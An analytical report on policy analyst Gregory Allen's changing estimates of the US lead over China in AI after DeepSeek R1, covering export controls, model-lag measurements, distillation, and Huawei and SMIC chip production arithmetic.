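# Gregory Allen's 2025 reassessment of the US–China AI race after DeepSeek

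## Allen's position before DeepSeek R1, and the chips and rules involved

Gregory C. Allen is an American policy analyst known for his work on export controls, the US rules that forbid or require a license for the sale of chips, chipmaking tools and related technology to China. He did most of that work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, where he defended the aim of the controls but criticized, often loudly, how the government wrote and enforced them. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that many people compared with the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Over the following year Allen revisited how far ahead the United States is, how many AI chips China can make, and what export controls can achieve. He had left a fairly full record of his views before R1, which helps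 show whether DeepSeek changed them.

Before joining CSIS, Allen spent three years at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, ending as its director for strategy and policy, he told a House committee in April 2025. At CSIS, he was running an AI governance project by October 2022 and directing the Wadhwani Center, which covers AI and advanced technologies, by April 2023. The Wire China introduced him as "one of the most influential analysts in Washington" on chip controls in a December 2023 interview, *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry*. By December 2025 he was a senior adviser at CSIS, and in April 2026 he announced his departure on its *The AI Policy Podcast*, of which he was the founding host.

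### The chips, and the rules up to January 2025

An AI chip, also called a GPU, is a processor for training AI models (creating them) or for inference (running them to answer users). Nvidia designs the leading ones, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, and the H800 and H20 are reduced versions for the Chinese market. Programmers write software for all of these chips using Nvidia's platform, CUDA, which is a large part of why customers stay with Nvidia. Huawei's competing chips are the Ascend 910B and 910C, which use Huawei's own platform, CANN. One 910C combines two 910B dies (a die is a single chip cut from a silicon wafer).

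Three measures are common in arguments about Chinese chip production. Wafers per month (WPM) is a factory's capacity. Yield is the share of chips that work as intended. The node, given in nanometres, is the generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller nodes are more advanced. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was producing at 7 nm while TSMC was several generations ahead.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its older instrument is the Entity List, which names organisations that may receive US technology only under licence. The first Trump administration added Huawei in May 2019. Huawei responded by designing more of its own chips and ordering them from factories abroad, so in May and August 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American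 tools. TSMC depends on such tools, so it had to stop supplying Huawei. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December. The US government had also persuaded the Dutch government to keep EUV lithography machines out of China. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to pattern the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its chip export controls from named Chinese companies to all of China. Allen explained the new rules that month in the CSIS paper *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. They restricted a chip only if it passed both 300 trillion operations per second of processing and 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect, the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia could therefore go on selling fast processors with slower interconnects, such as the H800. A second set of restrictions stopped American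 equipment, spare parts and advice from reaching Chinese factories that produced advanced chips.

BIS revised the rules in October 2023. As Allen explained to The Wire China, the rules could now restrict a chip for its processing power alone, and a new measure of processing power per square millimetre of silicon made it harder to combine small chips as a substitute for a large one. The revision also covered some Dutch deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older lithography equipment that SMIC was using in place of EUV.

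The US next restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that a manufacturer packages with an AI chip. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The interim final rule of 2 December 2024 added eight new control categories and revised eight more, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Allen describes the rule in the CSIS paper *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, also from December 2024. The rule's country-wide ban applies to memory that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which in practice leaves China with nothing newer than the HBM2 standard of 2016. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time.

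The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. The AI Diffusion rule of 13 January 2025 divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy chips freely, countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy none, and every other country could buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. The Trump administration decided to rescind the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Foundry rule of 15 January requires chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless its designer has approval or the chip is shown to be too small to qualify. This is meant to prevent front companies from ordering chips for Huawei.

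### The American lead: no number

Allen published four long CSIS papers on these controls between October 2022 and December 2024. None of them gives an estimate, in months or years, of the American lead in AI models. Neither does CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the transcript of a podcast from 13 January 2025, one week before R1. So if he gives a figure later in 2025, it is his first rather than a revision. His earlier and later views can still be compared in direction and emphasis.

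Allen did not initially see China as far behind. The 2022 CSIS paper described it as a global leader in AI research and commercialisation, with chip designers "not far off" Nvidia and AMD. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* comes closest to putting a number on the gap, placing the Chinese designers Biren and Cambricon "perhaps only a year behind Nvidia" before October 2022. That estimate concerns the quality of China's chip designs and is little evidence of how its models compared.

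Allen expected the gap to widen over time. Washington planned to keep its performance thresholds fixed while hardware elsewhere improved, so China would fall further behind with each new generation. He still reasoned this way in December 2024, when he wrote that frontier AI's demand for chips was about to grow another tenfold within a year and that no reported smuggling was large enough to keep up.

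In the same CSIS paper, Allen described DeepSeek as the lab most people regarded as China's leading developer of frontier models, and acknowledged that Chinese models were "approaching the global state of the art". He read this as support for the controls. He cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that his company's problem was the chip bans, not money, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American lab Anthropic, who thought only access to computing power separated DeepSeek from the Western frontier. Both may have been biased, since Liang had an interest in blaming the bans and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. Still, a strong DeepSeek model did not in itself contradict what Allen had written, because he had told readers at most seven weeks before R1 that the lab was short of chips, not talent.

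In the January podcast, he focused instead on an American result, the score of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. He took this to mean that AI progress could continue without obvious obstacles, and that the Diffusion rule was the administration's emergency measure to reach transformative AI before China.

### What China could make

On production Allen did give numbers, and they had already moved before DeepSeek.

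In 2022 Allen expected the tool restrictions to hurt Chinese chipmaking badly. He wrote that Chinese plants might have to slow or halt production without American parts and support staff, and that a Chinese toolmaking industry without American components would be starting from scratch. In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor from SMIC. In his CSIS paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (autumn 2023), Allen conceded that SMIC's best technology had advanced, although the policy was supposed to push it backwards. Unnamed industry sources had told him that SMIC had 35,000 wafers per month of advanced capacity, about a third of it at 7 nm, with a yield of roughly 50 percent. He thought it would likely soon reach 35,000 wafers per month at 7 nm alone. He estimated that if SMIC used all of that capacity for AI chips, it could make perhaps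 10 million a year even at low yields.

That did not happen on the schedule he had expected. In December 2024 he described SMIC as stuck in the low tens of thousands of 7 nm wafers a month, and in the January podcast he put the figure at 20,000, adding, "That is not a lot of chips." He credited the controls, specifically the shortage of advanced etching and deposition tools, which carve and lay down the layers of a chip. The December paper compared SMIC's output with an earlier hope of hundreds of thousands of wafers a month, but in 2023 he had reported a planned 35,000 for SMIC's most advanced plant, and the shortfall is much smaller when measured against that plan.

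Allen concluded from the 20,000 figure that Huawei could not come close to meeting China's own demand for AI chips, because SMIC also needed the line for phone, laptop and data-centre processors. He said the idea that Huawei would be exporting AI chips within a few years was "just not credible", and that most of those it had so far had come from TSMC through shell companies. In his view, a country that turned down American terms would get no AI chips at all. Yet the ratio from his 2023 arithmetic, applied to 20,000 wafers, still gives more than 5 million chips a year if SMIC makes nothing else. That is an upper bound which ignores memory and packaging, but it suggests that his confidence in January depended as much on how Huawei and SMIC would divide their wafers as on how many they had.

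His view of Chinese toolmaking changed less. In 2023 industry experts told him that Chinese firms together could not supply even 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm factory needs. The CSIS paper *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from late 2024, found that Chinese firms sold 9.6 percent by value of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023. The research firm Bernstein put the share at 15 percent. Nearly all of this equipment was for older nodes. He had told The Wire China that domestic machines for etching and deposition in memory chips were "years away, but not decades away", while a Chinese EUV machine "might be a decade away or more".

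### What controls could achieve

Allen's best-known description of the October 2022 policy is "strangling with an intent to kill". He was describing the government's purpose, but he plainly approved, calling the package an astutely targeted step forward. Critics at the time objected that banning Nvidia's chips would give Chinese designers a captive market. Allen accepted the reasoning but answered that it applied only to a ban on chips alone. The new package also restricted design software, factory tools and the components inside those tools, so that nobody would be able to supply that market. He still saw gaps in the policy. Chinese subsidiaries abroad could buy chips, the allies had not signed up, and BIS had far too small a budget for the job.

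A year later, his argument was mostly about those gaps. He wrote in the 2023 CSIS paper that the United States had incurred "essentially all of the costs" of an aggressive policy without all of the potential benefits. He told the Wire China that it was "the worst of all possible worlds" to keep signalling an intent to hold China back while selling it the means to escape. He also thought chip controls could only do so much. If Washington left its thresholds unchanged for long enough, the chips Nvidia was permitted to sell to China would become so poor that Chinese firms would sensibly switch to domestic ones. He had expected the same mechanism to widen the American lead, and he did not say at what point one effect would overtake the other.

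By late 2024 Allen had settled on a modest goal. He thought no American policy would persuade Beijing to give up on self-sufficiency in chipmaking tools, so the United States should make the effort "as expensive and complicated as possible". In support, he pointed out that China had set targets for replacing foreign tools in 2015, well before the modern controls, and that it came to dominate solar cells without any controls. This shows that the ambition came first, but it is weaker evidence on whether the controls sped up China's efforts. Allen acknowledged this. He agreed that American action against the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018 had made China's leaders keener on self-sufficiency, and said his data on research spending fitted more than one explanation.

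The December 2024 paper is probably the best single statement of Allen's position. In it he admitted "many failures" under two presidents, complained that Washington updated its rules once a year while Chinese buyers stockpiled within weeks, and still held that "the greatest potential impacts are actually ahead". When he discussed the new rules with the analyst Dylan Patel for ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, the host summarized their reaction as "We were not impressed." Five or six weeks later, on the January podcast, Allen sounded much happier. He said the strategy was meant to keep Huawei from making enough AI chips, and that this was "exactly what it has succeeded in doing". He was answering Senator Ted Cruz's complaint that the Diffusion rule would crush American semiconductor leadership, which may account for some of the difference. The shift in his views in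 2025 looks bigger when compared with the podcast alone than with the December paper.

### Sources for 2025

- **29 January:** CSIS's *DeepSeek Deep Dive* (2025), a podcast recorded nine days after R1. Only the show notes are available, and they list topics without giving his answers.
- **7 March:** CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, his main reassessment, in 21 "key judgments".
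- **April:** testimony to the House. Allen said that many of his remarks reflected the March report, so it is not really a separate reading.
- **April and August:** podcast episodes on Nvidia's H20, dated 10 and 23 April and 14 and 27 August. These too are known from the show notes in the CSIS feed, which can date his attention to a subject but not his opinion of it.
- **2 December:** testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

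## How far ahead the United States is

Allen gave his first figures for the American lead in the CSIS report of 7 March 2025. He writes about "the gap" as if it were one thing, but he measures it in three ways:

- The model lag is the age of the American models that China's best model matches. Allen thought DeepSeek had caught up with the best American models of mid-2024, which makes the lag about seven months when R1 came out.
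- The AGI lead is how much sooner American firms would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level. Allen thought they would probably get there first, but he considered it unrealistic to hope for "more than a year or two", however aggressive the export controls were.
- The computing gap is the difference in the number and quality of AI chips that each country can put to work. Allen gave no figure for it, but by December 2025 he was calling it the largest single advantage the United States had.

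A Chinese company can build a model that competes with American ones and still have too few chips to serve everyone who wants to use it. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company suffered outages and had to stop accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it had probably run out of computing capacity.

### What DeepSeek had achieved

Allen's date of mid-2024 probably makes DeepSeek look further behind than it was. His two examples of matching American models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which was previewed in September and fully released in December. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. R1 scores 139 on it, above the June version of Sonnet (130) and September's o1-mini (137) but below the full o1 (143), which suggests a lag of between one and four months.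 The margins of error overlap, but Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, gave a similar estimate in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), saying that R1 had followed o1 by about two months.

Allen argued that the performance and low cost of DeepSeek's models should not have surprised anyone. AI researchers had been getting more out of each unit of computing power for over a decade, and a model that needs a data centre one year often runs on a single chip a few years later. It was easy to predict that some lab would reach DeepSeek's level of efficiency, but much harder to tell which. The surprise was that the lab was Chinese, with a technical team educated almost entirely in China. Allen also rejected the theory that the results were propaganda, because American researchers had already reproduced some of them. Some of DeepSeek's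 methods were new, while others had been found earlier by American firms that kept them secret.

This is reasonable, but Allen never compares DeepSeek's savings with the trend, so readers have to take it on trust that R1 was on schedule. He had already written in December 2024 that Chinese models were close to the state of the art, so the original research must have surprised him more than the quality of the model.

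The trend comes from Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms improve AI performance by a factor of 3 each year and that growth in computing power improves it by a further factor of 4.6. Together they give an improvement of 13.8 times a year, or just over 36,000 times (13.8⁴) over the four years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. Moore's Law, under which chip performance doubles every two years, would give only about 4 times over the same period. Allen rightly calls his estimate "highly oversimplified". It assumes that both rates hold for four years, and it measures the effective computing power behind a model, so it doesn't imply that a model will be 36,000 times better at its work.

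The same arithmetic can turn a computing gap into a time lag, though Allen does not do this. If both countries improve 13.8-fold a year, a country with a tenth of the computing power and equally good algorithms is about ten and a half months behind. A one-year lag corresponds to a gap of about 14-fold, and a two-year lag to about 190-fold, so "a year or two" already allows for a very large American advantage in chips. Allen argued that DeepSeek's discoveries could help American firms more, because DeepSeek had published them and American firms could apply them to many more chips. That would let American firms serve more customers, but an efficiency gain that both countries share would not by itself change the lag.

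DeepSeek's famous training cost, $5.576 million, comes from its paper on V3, the model it released a month before R1. The company reported 2.788 million GPU-hours, about what 2,000 chips would use running continuously for 58 days, and priced each hour at $2. According to Allen, this covers only the final, successful training run, not the hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning, or the computing needed to run the model for users. It also treats the chips as rented. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which Allen cites, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much, though those servers did other work too. Allen did not accuse DeepSeek of deception, since its paper was clear about what the figure included. The mistake was comparing it with an American lab's entire development budget.

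### From secrets to data centres

If a Chinese lab can catch up within months, an American lab's lead in models is hard to protect. Allen gave two reasons to expect this to continue.

The first is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Allen thought the evidence "quite strong", because DeepSeek's early models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. That is weaker evidence than he suggests, since the web already contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing and a model could have picked up the phrase there. He is more convincing when he argues that distillation would break OpenAI's terms of service, but an American judgment would do little to a company in China. When the American chipmaker Micron accused a Chinese firm of stealing its secrets,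 the firm sued Micron in a Chinese court and won an order blocking sales of 26 Micron products.

The second reason is that secrets leak. Allen listed a Google employee charged with stealing AI trade secrets, the theft of chip designs from Nvidia, and a 2024 trip by DeepSeek's chief executive to San Francisco, where he met OpenAI researchers. Even without knowing a lab's full method, a rival can save months by learning which research directions failed.

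Allen concluded that advantage in AI could be moving from "a secret that one keeps", such as the trained model, to "an asset that one controls", such as a data centre. Running a model takes more chips when it has more users or spends longer computing each answer. Unlike a trained model, a data centre cannot be sent to China electronically, and export controls can limit who builds one.

Allen's worst case was that AI would resemble the drug industry. A typical new drug takes around $2.4 billion and 10 to 15 years to develop, and once its patent expires, other companies can copy it for a tiny fraction of that. Drug companies invest anyway because the patent gives them 20 years of exclusive sales. AI labs have no such protection that China would respect, so they could be paying for research that their competitors get almost free.

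This comparison weakens Allen's own conclusion, because cheap copying also reduces a lead built on computing power. A lab that copies needs fewer chips to reach a given level. American companies also fund their data centres with money from investors who expect a return, and copies could take that return away. Allen raised the investment problem for AI in general but did not apply it to the data centres his conclusion relies on.

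Allen quotes Brundage's answer to the first half of the objection. Brundage told Schneider that even if distillation worked perfectly and both countries had the same model, the country with more chips could run more copies of it, on more problems, for longer. This is a good argument that the computing gap would still matter, but it does not rule out the model lag disappearing.

Both halves of the objection looked stronger in 2026. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese developers were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the chips they could not buy. In July, the Beijing lab Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 percent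 less than a leading Anthropic model and raised doubts about the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling its models on an industrial scale.

### March, April and December 2025

Allen's tone about DeepSeek cooled between March and April. In March he wrote that "the extraordinary attention focused on DeepSeek is justified", even if some of the conclusions people drew from it were not. In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee a month later, he called the media coverage of DeepSeek "out of proportion to its technical achievements". He thought the public had reacted partly to seeing the model's reasoning written out step by step, which was new to users of free chatbots, and partly to the model being Chinese.

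The two statements are compatible, because a technically unsurprising model can still matter a great deal to policy. Allen also told the House that DeepSeek should be a wake-up call, and his estimate of the model lag stayed the same, although the wording changed from "mid-2024" to "summer of 2024". But the emphasis changed, and the written testimony left out the "year or two" and any mention of AGI.

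In December Allen described the American lead to the Senate subcommittee in terms of computing power, not months or years. Five American companies were expected to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than the whole Apollo programme cost after adjusting for inflation. He said that without the Biden-era chip controls it was "possible, perhaps even likely" that the first cluster of a million AI chips would be built in China. In March he had made the broader claim that without the controls China might already be ahead in AI altogether. He gave no comparable total for Chinese computing power in December, so the size of what he considered the largest American advantage remained unclear.

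### Testing the "year or two"

Allen argues that even very strict controls would give the United States an AGI lead of at most two years. A longer lead under such controls would prove him wrong, but a shorter one would not. Nobody can observe this yet, and the available measurements are all of the model lag.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones.

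CAISI (2026) estimated the lag by testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. To compare models, CAISI gave each one a capability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. It fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

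DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI kept private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private result probably deserves more weight. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek admits in its technical paper to being three to six months behind, rather than two, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

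Kimi K3 then seemed to close most of the distance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, using Moonshot's own selection of benchmarks. Both American models were only weeks old. A joint British and American government evaluation found a much larger gap in hacking ability (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These preliminary tests covered one kind of skill and do not show how far K3 lagged in general.

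A Chinese lab looks closest to the United States on the day it releases a model, so the date of a measurement matters a lot. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October 2026 and scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that the newest models from OpenAI and Google, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. By 4 December, the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

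Even the largest gap that Epoch AI found is well below Allen's ceiling, and most of the others are well under a year. If anything, "a year or two" was generous to the United States. But these results only weakly support his claim, which assumed extremely aggressive controls that Washington never enforced. A lead in released models may also be a poor guide to a lead in AGI. If AI starts to speed up AI research, as Brundage expected in January 2025, a lead of a few months could grow much larger.

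In the same report, Allen repeated a riskier prediction from 2024, that the controls would hurt China most in the years ahead, as computing power grew. If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones. By late 2026, public measurements did not clearly show this, although CFR thought the true gap might be widening.

A better test began in November 2026. By then, the US government and American labs were restricting both chips and distillation, which Chinese developers had long relied on, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Chinese releases slow that much and the lag grows as a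 result, Allen will have been right about computing power, and his two-year ceiling will be seriously tested for the first time.

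## How many AI chips Huawei can make

If computing power is the most durable American advantage, China's best response is to make its own AI chips. In CSIS's March 2025 report, Allen called this the greatest strategic challenge for the United States beyond smuggling, and a bigger threat than DeepSeek. Washington can ban chip sales to China, but it can limit China's own production only by restricting the tools and parts its factories need.

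Allen had little doubt that Huawei could design chips. He told the Senate in December 2025 that Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in mid-2019. TSMC made that chip at 7 nm, and Nvidia did not sell a 7 nm AI chip until 2020. Huawei then lost access to TSMC and needed another manufacturer. It is now SMIC's most important customer, and Allen's sources thought it had enough political influence to limit how much of SMIC's capacity other Chinese chip designers could use.

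Allen estimates how many chips Huawei could assemble from parts it had already bought abroad and how many more SMIC could add each month.

### Parts from TSMC and Samsung

Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies, and that Huawei now had all of them. Each 910C needs two dies, so this was enough for 1 million chips. The dies must then be packaged with memory, and industry sources told Allen that about 75 percent survive this step. Those figures imply about 750,000 working chips, though Allen did not calculate the total himself. When he later wrote that Huawei and DeepSeek had a credible path to a cluster of a million Ascends, he was also counting on SMIC's production.

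If anything, his figure for the dies was low. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total above 2.9 million, enough for almost 1.1 million 910Cs at the same survival rate. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C also found TSMC dies inside, with memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

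Huawei had stockpiled this memory too. Allen's sources said it had enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly bought through shell companies. In August 2024, four months before the rule came out, Bloomberg reported the American plan to restrict HBM. Allen argued that the US had lost the element of surprise.

The grace period, as well as the leak, helped China stockpile HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in all, and that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline. China could therefore have bought much of this memory even if the plan had stayed secret until it was announced. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

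### How SMIC got its tools

SMIC's production was harder to estimate. Allen's sources told him in December 2024 that it had enough Dutch lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month across two Shanghai plants, including SN2, which made its 7 nm chips. But the shortage of American tools limited it to 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. It also had too few inspection tools, which made the causes of defects harder to find and kept the yield low.

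Other Chinese companies had the missing tools. The United States bans sales of some equipment to anyone in China, but restricts other equipment only for certain buyers or uses. A plant making older chips can often buy the less restricted equipment without a licence, while SMIC's advanced plant cannot. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, told American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and denied any connection to Huawei. Huawei's own plant in Dongguan had also bought tools legally.

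SiEn and Pensun did not have enough customers to keep all the tools they had bought in use. One of Allen's sources described their strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". According to his sources, the companies negotiated the sale of the tools to SMIC in late 2024 and completed it in early 2025. Moving the tools required a new American licence, but SMIC was already breaking American rules by making 7 nm chips with American equipment, so this requirement was unlikely to deter it.

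This shows that controls on particular buyers are weak, because they depend on what a buyer promises at the time of sale and the tools can be moved afterwards. A ban on the whole country would have stopped the original sales, but American suppliers would also have lost their legitimate customers there.

Allen put SMIC at 20,000 wafers a month in January 2025, but in March he reported that the company expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. The transfer explains the higher figure. The new information was about tools and was unrelated to DeepSeek.

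### From wafers to chips

Allen calculated how many Ascend chips SMIC could make if it used all 50,000 wafers a month for them. A 910B die measures about 666 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 20 percent, 16 of them work fully. This gives 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs, which use two dies each.

He noted that packaging would reduce this further, but did not calculate by how much. If 75 percent of chips survive packaging, the result is 300,000 chips a month, or 3.6 million a year. That is six finished 910Cs per wafer, which makes it easy to try other assumptions. All the totals in the table are additions to Allen's arithmetic.

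| 7 nm wafers a month | Yield | Share used for Ascend | Finished 910Cs a month | Finished 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 20% | All | 300,000 | 3.6 million |
| 50,000 | 20% | Half | 150,000 | 1.8 million |
| 50,000 | 40% | All | 600,000 | 7.2 million |
| 20,000 | 20% | All | 120,000 | 1.44 million |
| 20,000 | 20% | Half | 60,000 | 720,000 |
| 20,000 | 40% | All | 240,000 | 2.88 million |

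Allen thought it unlikely that SMIC would use all of its capacity for Ascends, because it had other chips to make. The rows that assume half the capacity are therefore more realistic, though half is an arbitrary figure.

The 40 percent yield figure comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report that cited two anonymous people. Allen's industry sources said the figure was wrong and the yield was still 20 percent. He suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted chips that worked at reduced performance.

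A rough check favours Allen. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die area and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI assumes that SMIC achieves a 70 percent yield on a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. The same defect density would give a yield of about 18 percent for the 910B. A 40 percent yield on the 910B would imply about 83 percent on the phone chip, well above the 50 to 70 percent that Allen's sources reported for phone chips. But the model is very sensitive to the phone chip's yield, and if that is really 50 percent, it predicts only 3 percent for the 910B.

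The arithmetic leaves out high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Making 400,000 910Cs a month would take more than 38 million stacks of HBM a year, about three times the Chinese stockpile. Allen said he did not know how much HBM Huawei had, and he named the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC as important partners. But he did not estimate their output, which soon mattered more than SMIC's.

### What an Ascend is worth

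DeepSeek reportedly found in tests that the 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference. By that measure, the 750,000 chips made from TSMC's dies would equal about 450,000 H100s, more than twice the 200,000 in what was then the world's largest AI cluster. The investment bank Barclays expected inference to grow to 70 percent of demand for AI computing by 2026.

Allen thought the 60 percent figure made the chip look better than it was. DeepSeek found the chip unattractive for training, and its CANN software was a serious problem. Huawei's own employees had called CANN "difficult and unstable to use", according to a 2024 Financial Times report. Allen's sources said DeepSeek expected Ascend chips running CANN to take years to become a viable alternative to Nvidia. Google, which had far more money to spend on the problem than DeepSeek, had needed two to three years to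 get significant results from moving its AI work from Nvidia's chips to its own.

DeepSeek could also help solve it. Its engineers had written some code below the level of CUDA, in a much harder language that controls Nvidia's chips more directly. Allen worried that a company with these skills, and an enthusiastic following among open-source programmers, could make CANN good enough for others to adopt.

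That has gone slowly so far. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In 2026, Epoch still judged Huawei's CANN software to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA, though it thought Chinese labs' shortage of chips could push them to improve CANN. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek was also running most of its inference on Western hardware.

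Linking the chips into a cluster was another difficulty, and a Beijing investor had told the Financial Times that this, rather than getting the chips, was the bottleneck. Huawei has done better here than Allen's report might suggest. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends into one fast network, while a comparable Nvidia system has 72 chips. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials had found the two systems equally good. Epoch AI also considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well its newest ones perform. CloudMatrix also needs more than five times as many chips as the Nvidia system, which is a drawback for a company that is short of them.

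### How many Huawei made

SMIC seems to have come close to the target of 50,000 wafers a month that Allen reported. Earlier in 2025, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year. In September, Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that it would reach 45,000 by the end of the year, rising to 60,000 in 2026. These are outsiders' estimates of all capacity at 7 nm and below, so they don't show whether SMIC met its target or narrowly missed it.

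Estimates of the number of AI chips differed much more. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Kessler also warned against a "false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low and estimated 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs. Kessler may have meant only chips with dies made in China, which would explain much of the difference.

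Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (CFR, 2025) uses 400,000 chips as a middle estimate and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. McGuire describes the higher figure as double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier. He attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which looks like a misreading of its forecast for 2026. Epoch AI, which relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its data, later also estimated 800,000. This is probably the best figure available, though the two estimates may not be independent.

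McGuire also suspected that SMIC had made few or none of the 910 dies, which is possible given estimates of Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 would have needed between 2.6 and 3 million dies, about as many as TSMC supplied. Patel and colleagues disagreed with McGuire and expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, with many left unused for lack of memory. Either way, SMIC's extra capacity did little to increase the number of finished chips in 2025. At Allen's yields, SMIC could have made that year's whole output with about 10,000 wafers a month, half its existing capacity.

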